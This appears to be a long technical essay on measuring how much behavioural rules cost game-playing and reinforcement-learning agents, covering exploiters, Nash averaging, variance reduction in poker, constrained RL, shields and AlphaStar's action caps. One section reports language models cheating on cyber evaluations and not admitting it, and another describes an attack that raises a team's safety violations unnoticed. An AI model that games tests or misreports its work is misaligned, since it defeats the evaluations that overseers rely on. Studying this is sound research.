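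Training is partly random, so two runs of the same procedure can produce agents of different strength. The number of training runs therefore matters as well as the number of games. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, reports win rates over 500 games, averaged over three random seeds. Another 500 games between the same two agents would measure their win rates more precisely, but could not show whether a new training run would give a similar result.

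The weakest design compares a model that follows a rule with a different model that does not. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) describes a tournament in which leading language models play two-player no-limit hold'em. If a model that seldom bluffs finished last, the cause might be its reluctance to bluff, poor arithmetic or a misunderstanding of the betting format. The same problem affects conclusions about honesty from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that different models take turns running. Such comparisons can suggest that a rule hurts performance, but confirming it requires testing the same model with and without the rule.

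### Choosing the opponents

Once an evaluator has two comparable agents, playing each against a fixed pool of opponents measures how much the rule lowers performance in everyday play. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent whose training opponents could serve as a model for such a pool: a league of its strongest rivals, hand-written weak players modelled on common human types, and frozen earlier versions of itself. The weak players matter when testing a rule because some moves earn most of their money from opponents' mistakes. Banning such a move might greatly reduce winnings against the weak players without reducing them against the league.

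Another option is to play the agent against a copy of itself without the rule. In a symmetric game, or one where the players swap seats, two identical agents score 50% on average, so the baseline is known in advance. However, the copy has not learned to exploit the rule, and if it plays an equilibrium strategy, the rule may not lower the agent's score at all, as in Kuhn poker.

Researchers estimate the adaptive-opponent cost by freezing the agent and training an exploiter against it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this method to Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Because Solly's strategy is fixed, a small network is enough for the exploiter. After the exploiters had trained for only 10,000 steps, Solly lost about 1 unit a round to them. They would have earned 2 units a round if they had won every round with a successful bid.

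When an exploiter beats a rule-following agent, the rule may not be the cause. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained exploiters that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. KataGo was under no behavioural rule. The exploiters were poor Go players that had learned to trick it into serious blunders, and the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack.

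An evaluator therefore needs to train exploiters against both agents, with the same effort, and compare the results. If exploiters win 90% of games against the rule-following agent and 85% against its unrestricted twin, the rule accounts for at most a small part of the agent's vulnerability. This comparison is still uncertain because, as *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) explains, a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and the difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference.

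### Why an average over a pool can mislead

The safest strategy for the agent forbidden to play scissors is to play rock a third of the time and paper the rest. The table compares its average points per round against three simple opponents with those of an unrestricted agent that plays each move equally often.

| Opponent | Agent without scissors | Unrestricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.67 | 0 |
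| Always paper | −0.33 | 0 |
| Always scissors | −0.33 | 0 |
| Average over one of each | 0 | 0 |
| Average over eight rock players, one paper player and one scissors player | +0.47 | 0 |

Suppose an agent in rock-paper-scissors is banned from playing scissors, and plays rock a third of the time and paper otherwise. Averaged over three opponents, one who always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, the ban seems to have no effect on the agent's score. With seven more rock players in the pool, the ban seems to raise its score by almost half a point per round. But an opponent who knows about the ban can win an average of a third of a point per round.

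Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give a similar example with three agents in a circle, each beating the next about 99% of the time. All three have the same average win rate. Adding a copy of one agent makes the agent that beats it appear to be the best, although no agent has improved. Elo ratings have the same flaw. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated developers who keep releasing whichever model gets the highest Elo rating on a set of prompts. Over time, the models specialised in the skills that the prompts over-represented.

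Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called Nash averaging. They record how every agent does against every other and treat the table of results as a new game, in which two imaginary players each choose an agent to represent them. They then calculate the equilibrium of this game, picking the most evenly spread one if there are several, and score each agent by its expected result against the equilibrium mixture. Adding copies of an agent doesn't change the scores, because the copies share the original's weight. In the pool of ten above, the eight rock players get a weight of 1/24 each, or one-third in total, and the score of the agent without scissors falls from 0.47 to 0.

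That corrects the distortion from duplicates, but it still misses the loss of a third of a point, because an equilibrium mixture is not chosen to exploit any particular agent. To find the worst case, an evaluator can solve the table as a game twice. One player picks from all the opponents both times. The other picks from all the available agents the first time, and only from those that obey the rule the second time. The values here are 0 and −1/3, and the difference is the full adaptive-opponent cost. Balduzzi and colleagues used a two-sided table to compare 20 agents on 54 Atari games, with one player choosing agents and the other choosing the games that were hardest for them. Humans tied with the best programs, which suggested that the programs' apparent lead came from a set of games that suited them.

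The answer still depends on which opponents are in the pool. If they all play rock, no weighting will show how much the ban on scissors can hurt performance. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes a way to fill such gaps during training. In each of six rounds, the researchers freeze their agent and train a new exploiter, which can see the agent's current strategy before choosing its own. They then calculate the mixture of exploiters that is hardest for every earlier version of the agent, and include it in the next round of training. An evaluator could use the same loop to build a test pool.

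In general-sum games, the evaluator must also choose the exploiter's objective. That study trains each exploiter to maximise its own payoff but weights the exploiters by how much the agent loses. Maximising the exploiter's payoff and minimising the agent's are the same goal in a zero-sum game, but they can conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, where the measured drop in performance depends on which one the evaluator picks.

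Nash averaging works only for two-player zero-sum games, and its weights can jump when the results change slightly. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to games with more players and mixed interests. It uses a looser kind of equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random and no player would gain by committing beforehand to a single strategy instead. An agent's rating is the change in payoff from switching to it, which is never above zero, and adding copies of an agent again leaves the ratings unchanged. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a type of task or user. This could help when a rule hurts performance in only a few situations, because a single rating would not show which ones.

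### How many games are enough

Small costs take many games to detect. For win rates p₁ and p₂, the number of games needed in each arm of the comparison is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of finding one when none exists.

| Win rates to tell apart | Games per arm |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | about 380 |
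| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 |
| 50% and 51% | about 39,200 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of games needed. Detecting a gap of five percentage points in win rate, or about 35 Elo points, takes more than 3,000 games across the two arms. Playing the rule-following agent against an unrestricted copy of itself reduces this to about 780 games, because the 50% baseline does not have to be measured. Small samples are a particular problem in crisis simulations, where a null result may mean only that the researchers ran too few games.

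It is safer to stop playing when the estimated difference between the agents is precise enough, whatever it turns out to be. Playing until a difference appears and then stopping produces too many false alarms. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers an open-source tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough.

### Removing luck from poker results

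Poker needs far more games, because the amount won or lost on a single hand can be many times a good player's average winnings per hand. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 90 mbb/hand, a huge margin by professional standards, yet the statistical significance of the result was borderline.

One way to reduce luck is to deal the same cards twice. Softmax, an AI research company, runs a poker benchmark that uses each shuffled deck for two hands and moves the players around the table in between, so much of the luck of the deal cancels out. Dealing identical cards to a rule-following agent and its unrestricted copy would likewise help an evaluator measure the rule's effect.

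*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduces a more powerful method, which corrects each result for the player's luck. Suppose we estimate that a king in Kuhn poker is worth +1 chip, a queen 0 and a jack −1, for an average of 0. If the agent receives a king and wins two chips, AIVAT subtracts 1 for the good card and records a win of one. If it receives a jack and loses one chip, AIVAT adds 1 and records 0. Over many deals the corrections average zero, so they do not favour any player. This holds even if the estimates are poor, though poor estimates remove less luck.

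AIVAT makes the same kind of correction for the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. It also averages over all the hands that player could have held, given its bets, instead of using only the hand it held. In two-player no-limit hold'em, Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation of results from about 26 chips a hand to about 8, where the big blind was 2 chips. The required sample size grows with the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands. Detecting an edge of 50 mbb/hand with 80% power would take roughly 530,000 hands by counting chips and 51,000 with AIVAT. Comparing two agents against a common opponent takes twice as many hands for each agent.

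Better estimates reduce the number of hands needed even further. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a roughly thirtyfold reduction in variance on the GTO Wizard benchmark, which makes the 5,000 hands that Provost and colleagues played with each language model as informative as about 150,000 ordinary hands. But a rule can make the method less effective, because AIVAT's estimates usually come from a program playing itself and fit less well when a player behaves differently. In Leduc hold'em, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the spread when both players used the strategy behind the estimates, but only 48% to 75% when one of them called and raised at random. If a rule makes an agent play unusually, that arm of the comparison may need more hands.

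The AIVAT correction can change the apparent result. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, lost 70 mbb/hand over 10,000 hands against professionals, with a standard error of 88. AIVAT changed the estimate to a win of 48, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm (2026) show in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that such adjustments can be manipulated. By fitting value estimates to the Pluribus hands after seeing the results, they made every player appear to win by more than 2,000 mbb/hand. With other estimates, they could "prove" that any given player had won or lost. Evaluators should set the value estimates before looking at the data.

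Kim and Sandholm also give less weight to hands where the estimates are uncertain. This reduced the number of hands needed by about 27% compared with simply counting chips, and by 43% compared with their own method without the weights, which was noisier than counting chips.

### Checking that the agent followed the rule

Playing a rule-following agent against an unrestricted one measures the cost of the rule only if the first agent actually follows it. In 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model tested for cheating attempted prohibited shortcuts in cyber evaluations, and that models did not reliably admit this when asked.

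Rule violations can change the result a great deal. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 language models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. When they were not told to avoid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The difference of about 15 points may overstate how much a ban would lower performance, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more often. An evaluator who compared only the pass rates with and without the instructions would have counted some passes obtained by cheating as successes for the rule-following agents.

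The most reliable way to enforce a rule is to have software outside the agent block forbidden moves. Where this is impossible, someone has to check the record of play. A single forbidden move proves that an agent broke a ban, but checking a cap on frequency requires statistics. If an agent is allowed to bluff 10% of the time and bluffs 14 times in 100 opportunities, it may well be obeying the cap, since chance alone would produce at least that many bluffs about one time in eight. Other rules, such as a ban on collusion, involve several players. Softmax's benchmark tests for collusion by measuring how much each player gives up to each of the others compared with the rest of the table.

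Evaluators should keep the games in which the agent broke the rule. An agent is most likely to cheat when it would otherwise lose, so excluding those games would leave an easier than average set and understate how much the rule hurts performance. Kouremetis avoids this by counting a pass obtained by cheating as a failure. Evaluators should also check how often the unrestricted agent makes the forbidden move. If it never does, the rule did not restrict play in those matches, and a finding of no performance loss may not hold against opponents who would make the move worthwhile.

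## Training agents under constraints with reinforcement learning

Agents for games too large to solve are usually trained with reinforcement learning, so their designers have to build the rule into the training. The usual approach is to train the agent to maximise its reward while keeping a second score, which measures how badly it breaks the rule, below a limit. The amount of reward the agent gives up depends on both the rule and the training method, and in some benchmark tasks the method accounts for all of the loss.

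### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a learning agent's task. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent's strategy is called a policy. The return is the total reward, often with later rewards counting slightly less.

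In a constrained Markov decision process, each step also produces a safety cost, such as 1 for every collision. (Researchers just say "cost", but the cost of a rule is a loss of return, which is a different quantity.) The agent's problem is then

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, C(π) is its expected total safety cost and d is the budget.

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast one earns 10 but crosses a playground, which has a safety cost of 1. The slow one earns 6 and has no safety cost. The robot's expected safety cost must not exceed a budget of 0.25. If it takes the fast route with probability p, its expected return is 6 + 4p and its expected safety cost is p. The best choice is p = 0.25, which gives an expected return of 7. An unrestricted robot would earn 10, so the constraint lowers the expected return by 3. Increasing the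 budget raises the expected return at a rate of 4 per unit, which is the shadow price.

This budget limits only an average, so the robot still crosses the playground on one trip in four. If the rule forbade crossing altogether, the robot would earn 6, which is 4 less than it would earn without the rule.

If we instead subtract a fixed penalty for each crossing, the robot always takes the fast route when the penalty is below 4 and never takes it when the penalty is above 4. At exactly 4, it has no reason to prefer any mixture of routes to any other. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) reported a similar jump in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, where a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot broke the safety constraint by a huge margin, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any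 reward.

### Lagrangian training

Lagrangian training adjusts the penalty as the agent learns, much as Constrained CFR adjusts its fines. It repeats three steps.

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm measures the average safety cost C.
2. The algorithm changes the penalty λ to λ + α(C − d), or to zero if that is negative, where α is a step size.
3. It scores each action by its effect on return minus λ times its effect on safety cost, and shifts the policy towards actions with higher scores.

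The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. If training converges, λ equals the shadow price.

Training often doesn't converge. Suppose α is 0.1 and the delivery robot always takes whichever route currently scores higher. While it takes the fast route, it exceeds the budget by 0.75, so λ rises by 0.075 a round. When λ passes 4, the robot switches to the slow route, and λ falls by 0.025 a round until the robot switches back. Over many rounds the robot takes the fast route a quarter of the time, as it should, but at any moment its policy is either "always fast" or "always slow". Constrained CFR avoids this because its output is the average of all its strategies. A neural-network agent usually uses the final policy from training, which may be well over the budget or needlessly far below it.

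Real networks change more gradually than this robot, but they also oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that the penalty lags a quarter of a cycle behind the safety cost because it responds to the accumulated excess. They damp the oscillations by making the penalty also depend on the current excess and how fast it is changing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still found oscillations and frequent violations with both the original method and the damped one. Their controller reduced violations by up to 74%.

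With Lagrangian training, a policy can be expected to obey the rule only after it has converged. Starting with a high penalty gives more protection early on, but it can reduce reward. When Achiam and colleagues started the penalty, λ, at 1,000 in their simplest tasks, the agents stayed within the budget but earned substantially less. Early compliance also may not last. Their four-legged robot roughly kept to its zone until it learned to run, after about 350 rounds of training, and its safety cost then jumped faster than the penalty could rise.

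### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation to keep the agent close to its budget after every update. Each update has five steps.

1. The agent plays some episodes, from which the algorithm estimates how small changes to the network would affect return and safety cost.
2. The algorithm sets a limit, δ, on how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones on average. The policies inside this limit form the trust region, where the estimates should still be accurate.
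3. Within the trust region, it finds the change that most increases the estimated return while keeping the estimated safety cost within the budget. It calculates the penalty from scratch each time, so there is no old value to lag behind.
4. It checks the proposed change against the collected data and shrinks it until the estimated safety cost is acceptable.
5. If nothing in the trust region meets the budget, it ignores return and reduces the safety cost as fast as it can.

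If the algorithm could solve step 3 exactly, the new policy would satisfy

C(π) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies the weight of a reward or safety cost once for each step into the future. ε is the largest change in expected safety cost, across all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. This guarantee can be very weak. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400ε. If a single step can add at most 1 to the safety cost, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is below about 0.07.

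In experiments, the method did much better than its guarantee. It held the safety cost almost exactly at the limit in the simplest tasks and close to it in the others, with no general loss of return compared with Lagrangian training. But Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) point out in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* that estimation errors force it to take extra recovery steps, which don't always work well. In most of their tasks, Achiam and colleagues created a safety margin by adding the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon to the safety cost.

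### Shields

Both of these methods let the agent break the rule while it learns. A shield is software that replaces the agent's unsafe actions before they reach the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an algorithm builds the shield from a formal statement of the rule and an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. The shield works with any learning algorithm, and in most of the experiments the agents learned better with it.

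A shield for a moving vehicle has to act well before a violation. A car heading for a wall one metre away at 100 km/h has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The shield must therefore keep the car in states from which it can still avoid a crash. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to intervene. A simplex filter hands control to a simple backup controller at the last safe moment. The other kind of filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle safe, and tends to intervene earlier. Either filter can use a safe region its designers defined in advance, or simulate whether the backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe.

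If the model is right, a shield prevents every violation, including during training. But shields are often too cautious, because designers who are unsure where the safe region ends have to draw it too small, which also rules out some safe moves. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that methods that confine an agent to an estimated safe set often produce both low safety costs and low rewards.

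An agent can also come to depend on the safety filter it trains with. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents on three tasks, some with a filter and some without, then tested them both with and without one. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must get within 20 metres of it at under 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the two get closer. The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm, PPO, with a simplex filter that simulated its backup controller.

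| Task | Penalty for triggering the filter | Success with the filter on | Success with it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Without a penalty, an agent has little reason to learn to brake, because the filter brakes for it. The penalty made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out, and agents trained the same way with different random seeds differed widely.

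Filters can also weaken exploration, since an agent learns little about actions it never carries out. Agents whose filter made many small corrections reached high returns more slowly than agents whose filter intervened only at the last moment. The worst results came from recording the filter's action in the training data as if the agent had chosen it. On a pendulum-balancing task with a maximum score of 1,000, PPO agents trained this way averaged 851 with the filter and 307 without it.

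In other cases the filter helped. Agents trained with a filter whose safe region the designers had defined in advance, and penalised when it intervened, succeeded in 89% of two-dimensional docking attempts with the filter switched off. Agents trained with neither filter nor penalty succeeded in 47%, and those trained with only a penalty for breaking the speed limit succeeded in 68%. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a similar benefit for controllers that learn to act less often in order to save communication. The average interval between their actions was 1.27 to 1.84 times as long when they trained with the shield and its penalty as when they trained without them. In these tasks the rule encourages behaviour that the task already requires, since a spacecraft has to slow down to dock, whereas a ban on bluffing does not help a poker agent in this way.

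### How much return agents lose in benchmarks

Most benchmarks in this field descend from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for testing whether agents can learn while respecting safety constraints. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's standard framework in the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, followed in 2023.

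*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison. The researchers trained seven constrained methods and unrestricted PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten random seeds each and a budget of 25 per episode. The table compares unrestricted PPO with the best constrained method that stayed within the budget on the same task.

| Rule | Change in return, easiest level | Change in return, hardest level |
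|---|---|---|
| Avoid hazards on the way to a target | −6% | +118% |
| Avoid hazards while pushing a block | 0% | −18% |
| Stay inside a boundary while circling | −10% | −55% |
| Keep a robot arm clear of hazards | −14% | −39% |
| Keep certain feet off the ground | −1% | −99% |
| Step around marked areas | +11% | −61% |
| Stay under a low ceiling | −7% | −29% |
| Keep below a speed limit | −55% | −65% |

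Stricter rules generally reduce return more, but the percentages don't reliably show how much of the loss is unavoidable. Since a rule never raises the best possible return, a gain of 118% can only mean that PPO learned the task badly. The table also uses the best result from seven methods in each case, so it understates how much return a typical method lost under the rules.

The low-ceiling task shows how large the training shortfall can be. At the easiest level, unrestricted PPO had a safety cost of 20, which was already within the budget. Yet all seven constrained methods earned less than PPO, by between 7% and 65%, with standard Lagrangian training losing 47%. All of this loss was avoidable, because PPO's policy obeyed the rule and earned more.

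Some constrained agents earned almost no reward. At the hardest level of the task that restricts which feet may touch the ground, a six-legged robot has to walk on its two middle feet. Five of the seven methods earned a reward of 0.1 or less, compared with 15.6 for PPO, and used at most 1.6 of their budget of 25.

General training settings often mattered more than the choice of safety method. On the block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues reduced how much the policy could change in one update. This raised the returns of three constrained methods from 25–34 to 81–82, while safety costs stayed near the budget. PPO had earned 64.5 with the original setting. A study that tuned only PPO or only the constrained methods could therefore find that constraints greatly reduce performance or that they improve it. Hamilton and colleagues reran earlier studies and found that several had given the safe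 method easier starting positions or more tuning. When they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the budget. Lagrangian training lost much more return when they cut the budget from 25 to 15 than it gained when they raised it to 35. The coin-toss argument predicts this pattern for ideal agents. There was no single best method on industrial planning problems either. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) found that different methods struck different balances between reward and violations.

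The rules in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) are mainly ethical. Its 134 text games have labels for choices that involve deception, killing, theft and other harms. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues used ten of the games to compare two ways of restraining an agent. The first applies a fixed penalty during training to actions that a classifier predicts to be harmful. The second leaves the trained agent unchanged and mixes its action probabilities with those of a classifier that assigns higher probabilities to harmless choices.

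| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 29.7 | 162 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 |
| Steered after training, half weight on the classifier | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered after training, full weight on the classifier | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |

The training penalty removed most of the excess violations and reduced the agent's points by 7%. Half-weight steering brought total violations slightly lower but reduced points by 47%. The steered agent had not learned other ways to earn the points it gave up, which is also the problem with deleting bluffs from a finished poker strategy. Steering did reduce deception further when aimed at it, cutting the deception score from 142 to 79, compared with 98 for the training penalty. It also needs no retraining, which matters to a designer whose rules change often.

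### Constrained Markov games

No opponent adapts to the agent in any of these benchmarks. A constrained Markov game extends the model to several agents that act simultaneously. Their joint action determines the next state and each agent's reward and safety cost, and each agent has its own safety budget. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) defines an equilibrium of such a game as a set of strategies that meets every agent's budget and in which no agent can do better by switching to another strategy that meets its own budget.

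Constrained Markov games are difficult because one player's choices can affect whether another player complies. The set of strategies a player is permitted to use can therefore change whenever its opponent changes strategy. In the patrol problem of Davis and colleagues, this set was fixed because the patroller's chance of getting home depended only on its own moves and on luck.

Constrained games sometimes have too many equilibria to give a single figure for the performance loss. Suppose two delivery robots share a budget of 0.25. If one uses all of it, it earns a reward of 7, and the other must take the slow route and earns 6. Neither can improve its reward without breaking the shared limit, so this is an equilibrium, and so is every other way of dividing the full budget. The rule therefore lowers a given robot's reward by anything from 3 to 4, depending on which equilibrium learning reaches.

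Other games have no equilibrium. Suppose a single delivery robot has a rival that can block the slow route and gains whatever the robot loses. The blocked route earns the robot only 5 and has a safety cost of 1, because the robot has to push through a crowd. A robot that keeps to its budget must use the slow route most of the time, so the rival does best by always blocking it. But then both routes have a safety cost of 1 and the robot cannot keep to its budget, so no pair of strategies satisfies the definition of an equilibrium. Without the budget, the game has an equilibrium in which the robot always takes the fast route and earns 10.

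*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) traces the theory back to Gerard Debreu, who proved in 1952 that equilibria exist in a broad class of games with linked constraints. His theorem requires each player to have a permitted strategy whatever the others do, and the blocked robot has none. Even when an equilibrium exists, finding one is generally intractable, with or without constraints. A mediator who recommends actions to the players can help them coordinate. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) shows that constraints can then stabilise outcomes that would otherwise be unstable, because a player who would gain by ignoring a recommendation may be unable to do so without breaking a constraint.

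### Cooperative tests and adversaries

Tests of safe multi-agent methods mostly avoid these problems by giving all agents the same goal. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses three cooperative tasks, in which agents carry a package past obstacles, stay in radio contact while they travel, or control traffic without overfilling a central area. It compares its method with an unrestricted team and with multi-agent versions of Lagrangian training and constrained policy optimisation. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), each agent controls some joints of a single simulated robot that must obey a speed limit. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) tests teams of simulated vehicles and drones, and counts an agent as successful only if it reaches its goal and stays safe throughout. Its method outperformed the alternatives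 on that measure and kept to the constraints even early in training.

These results show that a team can learn to share a limit, but they provide little evidence about the adaptive-opponent cost, because a teammate has no reason to use up the agent's budget. Cooperating to meet a limit can even make a team easier to attack. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents become more predictable when they rely on each other to stay within shared limits. Their attacker slightly alters what some team members observe, choosing the changes that raise the team's safety cost most after the other members have tried to compensate. The safety cost rose substantially while the team's reward held up, so an operator who watched only the reward would not have noticed the attack. A rival in a game would have to achieve this through its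 own moves rather than by tampering with sensors.

A rival that can force violations defeats all three training methods. In the blocked-route example, Lagrangian training keeps raising the penalty, but this doesn't affect the robot's choice because both routes have the same safety cost. The robot therefore takes the fast route, and the rival no longer has a reason to block the slow one. If the rival stops, the high penalty sends the robot back to the slow route, where the rival can block it again. Constrained policy optimisation switches to its recovery step but finds no change that would lower the safety cost, and a shield has no safe action to substitute.

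When the rival's influence is smaller, the agent can hold part of its budget in reserve. Suppose blocking adds only 0.2 to the safety cost of the slow route and leaves its earnings at 6. To stay within 0.25 even if the rival always blocks, the robot can take the fast route on only one trip in sixteen. It then earns 6.25, so the rule reduces its earnings by 3.75 instead of 3. This loss is the same whether or not the rival blocks, and if the rival never does, three-quarters of the budget goes unused. Designers can instead count only the violations that the agent causes, but they then need a way to assign blame, as they do when setting penalties for collisions in racing.

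## Limits on speed, contact and manoeuvre in video games, racing and air combat

Designers have restricted how game-playing agents behave for two main reasons. In video games they wanted fair contests with people, because it is hard to judge a program's strategy if it wins by clicking faster than any human could. In racing and air combat they also needed agents that people could safely compete against at close quarters. Some of these agents beat experts while following their rules, but that alone doesn't show that superhuman agents in general can be restrained and still win.

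### AlphaStar's limits in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings in real time. A player who acts faster can control more units at once. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that earlier programs had executed tens of thousands of actions per minute or viewed the whole map at once. They worked out limits for their own agent, DeepMind's AlphaStar, with professional players and the game's publisher, Blizzard.

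AlphaStar could perform at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Like a human player, it saw the map through a camera, and moving the camera counted as an action. It reacted after about 110 milliseconds, but could take longer to notice unexpected events because it decided in advance when to look next.

Under these limits, AlphaStar acted about as fast as its human opponents on average, but its fastest bursts were slower. It averaged between 183 and 211 effective actions per minute, depending on which of the game's three races it played, while the humans averaged between 165 and 205. Its peaks ranged from 571 to 823 actions per minute, and theirs from 873 to 4,166. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with a rating above 99.8% of ranked players.

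Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under tighter and looser caps on actions and estimated each one's Elo rating from 11,000 games. All the games used one map and one race.

| Cap on actions, relative to AlphaStar's | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No cap | 1,392 |

Halving the cap cost almost nothing, while cutting it to a tenth cost about 400 points. This fits the earlier finding that the first cuts tend to be the cheapest. But loosening the cap also made the agents worse. On the standard Elo formula, the agent with the usual cap would score about 70% against the agent with none. (The formula printed in the paper rises less steeply and gives 59%.)

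A cap never raises the best possible performance, so the drop of 148 points must come from training. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents with more actions may have learned to control individual units precisely instead of learning a variety of strategies. The training runs were also short. At the reported speed, 10 billion steps take a little over two days, whereas the final agents trained for 44 days. With longer training, the uncapped agent might have matched or outperformed the capped one.

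Loosening the limit on vision did help. Agents that had learned only by imitating human games won 87% of their games against the strongest built-in opponent when limited to a camera view, and 96% without that limit. An agent can use extra information about the map with the skills it already has, but it has to learn how to use extra actions.

An agent may also not use all the freedom it has. AlphaStar could target places outside its camera view more precisely than a person can, and could select units anywhere on the map, but it did not seem to exploit either ability. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to its human training data. AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games, and later reinforcement learning penalised it for departing from the imitated behaviour, so it had little reason to try moves that people cannot make.

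Adding a rule to a finished agent tends to overstate how much the rule reduces performance, and removing one tends to understate it because the agent has not learned to use the extra freedom. When DeepMind had the imitation-only version of AlphaStar play against itself under various caps on actions, AlphaStar's usual cap did not affect its performance, presumably because an agent that copies people seldom needs more actions than that.

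In DeepMind's exhibition matches of December 2018, a preliminary AlphaStar with no camera and a looser cap won all ten games against two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz and Dario Wünsch, although Wünsch was not playing his usual race. An early version with a camera then lost to Komincz. These results seem to suggest that the limits mattered a great deal, but the loss was a single game by a prototype, so it is weak evidence of how much the camera reduced performance.

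Wünsch, who advised DeepMind and co-wrote the paper, found the 2019 version of AlphaStar precise but not superhuman. He noticed that when it used the camera, it sometimes missed things if he did several at once. An opponent who knew this could plan for it. AlphaStar's ranked games could not measure that risk, because it played under anonymous accounts and its opponents had little chance to study it.

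### Teaching sportsmanship to GT Sophy

Racing drivers must avoid unfair contact, but the rules do not define it exactly. Officials called stewards review each incident and decide who, if anyone, deserves a penalty. In the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport, a penalised car has to slow to 100 km/h in certain parts of the track. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sony trained an agent, GT Sophy, to race under these rules. The game's data showed the agent when it had touched another car but not who was to blame.

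The agent earned reward for progress along the track and for gaining on other cars, and lost reward for leaving the track or hitting a wall. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes three attempts to add a penalty for collisions.

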